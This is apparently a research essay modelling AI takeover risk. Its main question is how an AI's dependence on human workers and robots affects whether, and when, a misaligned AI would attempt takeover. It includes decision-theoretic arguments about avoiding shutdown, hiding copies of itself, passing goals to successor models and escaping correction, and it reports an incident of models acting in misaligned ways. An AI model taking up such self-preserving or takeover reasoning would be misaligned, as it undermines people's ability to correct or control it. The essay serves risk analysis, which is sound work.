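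Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover relies heavily on assuming that the AI can win easily and by many routes. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure and avoid any route it dislikes, so even a tiny benefit makes takeover worthwhile. An AI with the goal of making one paperclip might then take over the world just to check that the paperclip existed. If the attempt had a 1 percent chance of getting the paperclip destroyed, takeover would be much less attractive. Dependence on people makes takeover harder and riskier, so an AI would need more to gain before trying it, though this does little to discourage a takeover that leaves nearly everyone in their job.

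One reader of the earlier essay argued that even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile for an AI, because it could sell its services and buy what it wanted instead of fighting people and rival AI systems. Another reader doubted that an AI with very different values would gain much from any peaceful option, and expected it to choose plans that looked harmless while shifting the balance of power in its favor. The first argument is strongest while AI needs people, because a war would disrupt its own supplies, and the second becomes stronger as robots replace people.

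Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when trade stops protecting people. In this model, θ is the fraction of its productivity that an AI keeps without human help. If AI makes people's resources k times as productive, people need a share of 1/k to live as well as they did before AI. A deal can then leave both sides better off, even if the AI doesn't care about people, as long as

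θ < 1 − 1/k.

This assumes that 1/k of all resources is also enough to support the workers and infrastructure the AI needs. If k is 4, people need a quarter of all resources, and such a deal is possible until the AI can produce 75 percent as much without people as with them.

The AI might still refuse to offer that deal. In the scenario Mohseni plots, people fall below their earlier standard of living before the AI reaches the threshold, because its bargaining power has grown. People could also protect themselves by threatening the AI with damage, but a given amount of damage matters less to an AI that produces more. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. That assumption fits the forecasts for robots, but new kinds of work for people could delay that independence.

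### How long an AI could afford to wait

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) describes a case in which an AI gains nothing by waiting to take over. The AI earns the same reward in every period and values a reward in the next period 99 percent as much as one now. In each period, people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down for good. Cooperating is worth about 50 rewards to this AI. Taking over is worth 99, minus a one-time loss, because nobody can shut it down afterward. It should therefore take over unless the loss exceeds about 49 rewards. Because conditions never change, it should do so immediately or never.

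The model assumes that every takeover succeeds and that the AI can run forever afterward. Both assumptions may be wrong for an AI that needs people. Even if the takeover caused no losses, an AI that expected people to shut it down if it failed would need at least a 51 percent chance of success to gain from trying. If it were certain to succeed but killed its workforce, it would have to run for about 71 more periods to gain from the takeover. If a period is a month, that is almost six years, but an AI on an ordinary power grid might last about a day.

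Conditions also change as companies build more robots, so waiting can be better than both of Saklakov's options. Suppose that an AI cares only about eventually taking over. Its chance of success is q₁ now and q₂ after T years, and in each year it has a chance c of losing the opportunity. Waiting is better if

q₂ × (1 − c)^T > q₁.

With invented chances of 10 percent now and 80 percent after self-sufficiency, the AI can tolerate the following risks:

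| Years until self-sufficiency | Highest yearly risk at which waiting is better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 4% |

A long period of dependence therefore does not necessarily make an AI wait. If Lee is right that self-sufficiency is about fifty years away, a yearly discovery risk of only 5 percent would make acting now the AI's better choice, even if it had a 90 percent chance of failing.

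An AI could lose its opportunity if people discovered its goals, retrained it so that it no longer had them, or replaced it with a newer model or a competitor's. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for only 21 months, apart from a brief interruption. An AI that expected to be in use for a similar time could not wait ten years for robots unless it had hidden a copy of itself or expected its successors to share its goals. If it was helping to train those successors, it might be able to give them its goals.

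Replacement is a risk to the AI but does not always make people safer. If a company replaces one misaligned model with another, the problem remains. Frequent replacement could also give each model a reason to act quickly, before it is replaced.

Impatience has a different effect if it comes from the AI's goals rather than from fear of replacement. Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that an AI that cares mainly about the near future has less to gain from a takeover, especially a slow one, and is more likely to accept a deal with people.

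People face a similar choice, because their power over the AI falls as robots improve. Mohseni applies a result from the theory of war. A side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so the weakening side may prefer to act while it still can. Saklakov proves that no stable peace is possible if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, because rational people would shut it down first. But the proof assumes that both sides know each other's incentives, and nobody can read an AI's incentives from its weights.

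### Failed attempts as warnings

People are most likely to see a failed takeover attempt if misaligned AI systems rush to act while they still depend on human labor. Such a failure would warn people of the danger. An AI that acted early with a 10 percent chance of success would probably fail and give that warning, whereas one that waited for a 99 percent chance almost never would.

An AI could also try and fail because it misjudged its chances, for example by overlooking how much maintenance it needed. But by the time an AI has a realistic chance of success, it will probably be good at estimating that chance, so it would be risky to count on a failed attempt coming before a successful one.

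People might not recognize a failed attempt. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many observers called the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a "warning shot". But Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

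That was a real case of misaligned behavior, but it was not an attempt at lasting control, and it is little evidence of whether an AI would wait for robots. It does show how easily people could describe a more serious incident as a security failure and fix only the security. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It) predicts that future warnings will also be unclear, and argues that they will help much more if people prepare for them now.

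Greenblatt thinks that a failed takeover attempt could also kill many people, for example in a pandemic, and that this becomes more likely if many rogue AI systems exist.

### A simple model of the risk

Few published risk models include AI's need for people. Vermeer's team at RAND treats the ability to carry on without people as one of four conditions for extinction, so an AI either meets it or does not. Mohseni's θ measures independence on a scale but does not give a probability of catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that such models are rare because discussions of a sudden loss of control usually focus more on preventing or aligning superintelligence than on concrete scenarios and risk models.

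A short formula can show how the pieces fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast. It starts once somebody has deployed a misaligned AI capable of attempting a takeover, and it has four inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Chance that the AI takes over through people, by payment, deception, persuasion or force |
| h | Yearly rate at which people find and correct the AI |
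| D | Years until AI is self-sufficient (not the deployment event that D stood for earlier) |
| s | Chance that the AI takes over after that, if nobody has corrected it |

If the rate h stays constant, the chance that nobody corrects the AI within D years is e^(−hD), where e is about 2.718. A rate of 0.2, for example, gives people an 18 percent chance of correcting it in any one year. The chance of catastrophe is

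r + (1 − r) × s × e^(−hD).

The first term is the risk of a takeover through people. The second is the risk that the AI fails to take over that way, escapes correction until it is self-sufficient, and then takes over. With r = 0.1, h = 0.2, s = 0.8 and D = 3, the chance of escaping correction is 55 percent. The second term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.55, or about 40 percent, and the total is about 50 percent. The table keeps s at 0.8 and varies the other inputs.

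| r | h | D | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 years | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 years | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 years | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 years | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 10 years | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 50 years | 36% |

Without dependence, the formula gives an 82 percent chance of catastrophe for r = 0.1. Ten years of dependence reduce that to 20 percent if people correct misaligned systems fairly quickly, but only to 69 percent if they do so at a tenth of that rate. The second term depends only on the product of h and D, so doubling the rate of correction has the same effect as doubling the delay, and the delay has no effect if h is zero.

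Because of the route through people, even fifty years of dependence cannot bring the risk below 10 percent if r is 0.1, or below 40 percent if r is 0.4. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that nobody has proved irreversible loss of control impossible. That is a reason not to set r at zero, but it does not support any particular number.

Which input is most worth improving depends on how long the dependence lasts. If D is three years, doubling h to 0.4 cuts the risk from 50 to 32 percent, while completely blocking the route through people cuts it only to 44 percent. If D is ten years, either change cuts the risk from 20 to about 11 percent. For anyone who expects robots soon, finding misaligned systems quickly is therefore the top priority.

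A failed attempt by another AI could reduce the risk by making people search harder. Suppose D is ten years and h rises from 0.02 to 0.2 after such a warning. If the warning comes after two years, the risk falls from 69 to 24 percent. If it comes after eight years, the risk falls only to 51 percent, because people have just two years left to search harder.

### Why an average forecast is misleading

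Nobody knows D, and putting an average forecast into the formula makes the risk look too low, because losing some years adds more risk than gaining the same number removes. Suppose that D is equally likely to be 3 or 17 years, with r = 0.1 and h = 0.2. The formula gives a risk of 20 percent for the average D of 10 years. But it gives 50 percent for 3 years and 12 percent for 17 years, which average 31 percent.

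This matters for the disagreement between Cotra and Lee. Someone who thinks D is equally likely to be 5 or 50 years should put the risk at 23 percent. Using the average of 27.5 years would give only 10 percent, because it gives too little weight to the short forecast.

Uncertainty about h has the same effect, and people know even less about h than about D. If D is ten years and h is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, the risk is about 40 percent, twice the risk at the average rate of 0.2. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that people are bad at finding misaligned systems.

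Results from such formulas can vary widely with the inputs. Carlsmith's main estimate in 2021 was 5 percent, but when he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. The formula here is therefore more useful for comparing the effects of changes than for predicting how likely a catastrophe is.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats r as one fixed chance, but an AI that needed people for fifty years would have more time to find a way to rule them than one that needed them for three. Let a be the yearly rate at which it succeeds in taking over through people. If the dependence lasted forever, the AI would eventually either take over or face correction, and its chance of taking over first would be

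a / (a + h).

If a is 0.03, that chance is 13 percent when h is 0.2 and 60 percent when h is 0.02. A long dependence therefore protects people much less than the table suggests if they are slow to correct the AI.

The rate a would probably also rise over time, as the AI needed fewer people. The last years before the AI became self-sufficient could be the most dangerous for a takeover through people.

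The rate of correction could also change. Better tests might raise it, while an AI that learned to hide its goals would lower it. If h were 0.2 for five years and 0.02 for the next five, the risk in the ten-year example would be 34 percent rather than 20. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* hypothesizes that wars, even those not between great powers, could make a misaligned AI harder to detect and its damage harder to limit. If so, years of dependence could pass during a war with little progress on finding the AI.

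"Catastrophe" in the formula means takeover, not extinction. If a quarter of takeovers would lead to extinction, as Greenblatt roughly guesses, a 20 percent risk of takeover would mean a 5 percent risk of extinction. These risks apply only if somebody deploys a misaligned AI. If the chance of that were 50 percent, as in the invented example at the start, the overall risk of extinction by this route would be 2.5 percent. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent.

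Greenblatt's one-in-four guess may fit one kind of takeover better than the other. An AI that took over through people would have a reason to spare them at first, since, as he notes, killing fewer people might help it keep human allies during a transition. But he expects weaker AI systems to kill a larger share of people, because it would be harder for them to secure power otherwise.

People could also lose control without any takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki calculate existential risk by adding the chance of outcomes that involve a specified catastrophe to the chance of those that do not, such as gradual and permanent disempowerment. If the chance of takeover were 20 percent, and the chance of gradual disempowerment were 10 percent in the remaining 80 percent of cases, gradual disempowerment would add 8 percentage points to the total. AI's need for workers might reduce this risk while it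 lasted, but the formula does not include that effect.

Finally, the formula covers only one AI. If people corrected it, a company might later deploy another misaligned one. With three such systems in a row, each with an independent 20 percent chance of taking over, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 49 percent. People might learn enough from the first case to catch the next one sooner, but the number of robots would keep growing, so each new AI would need people for less time than the last.
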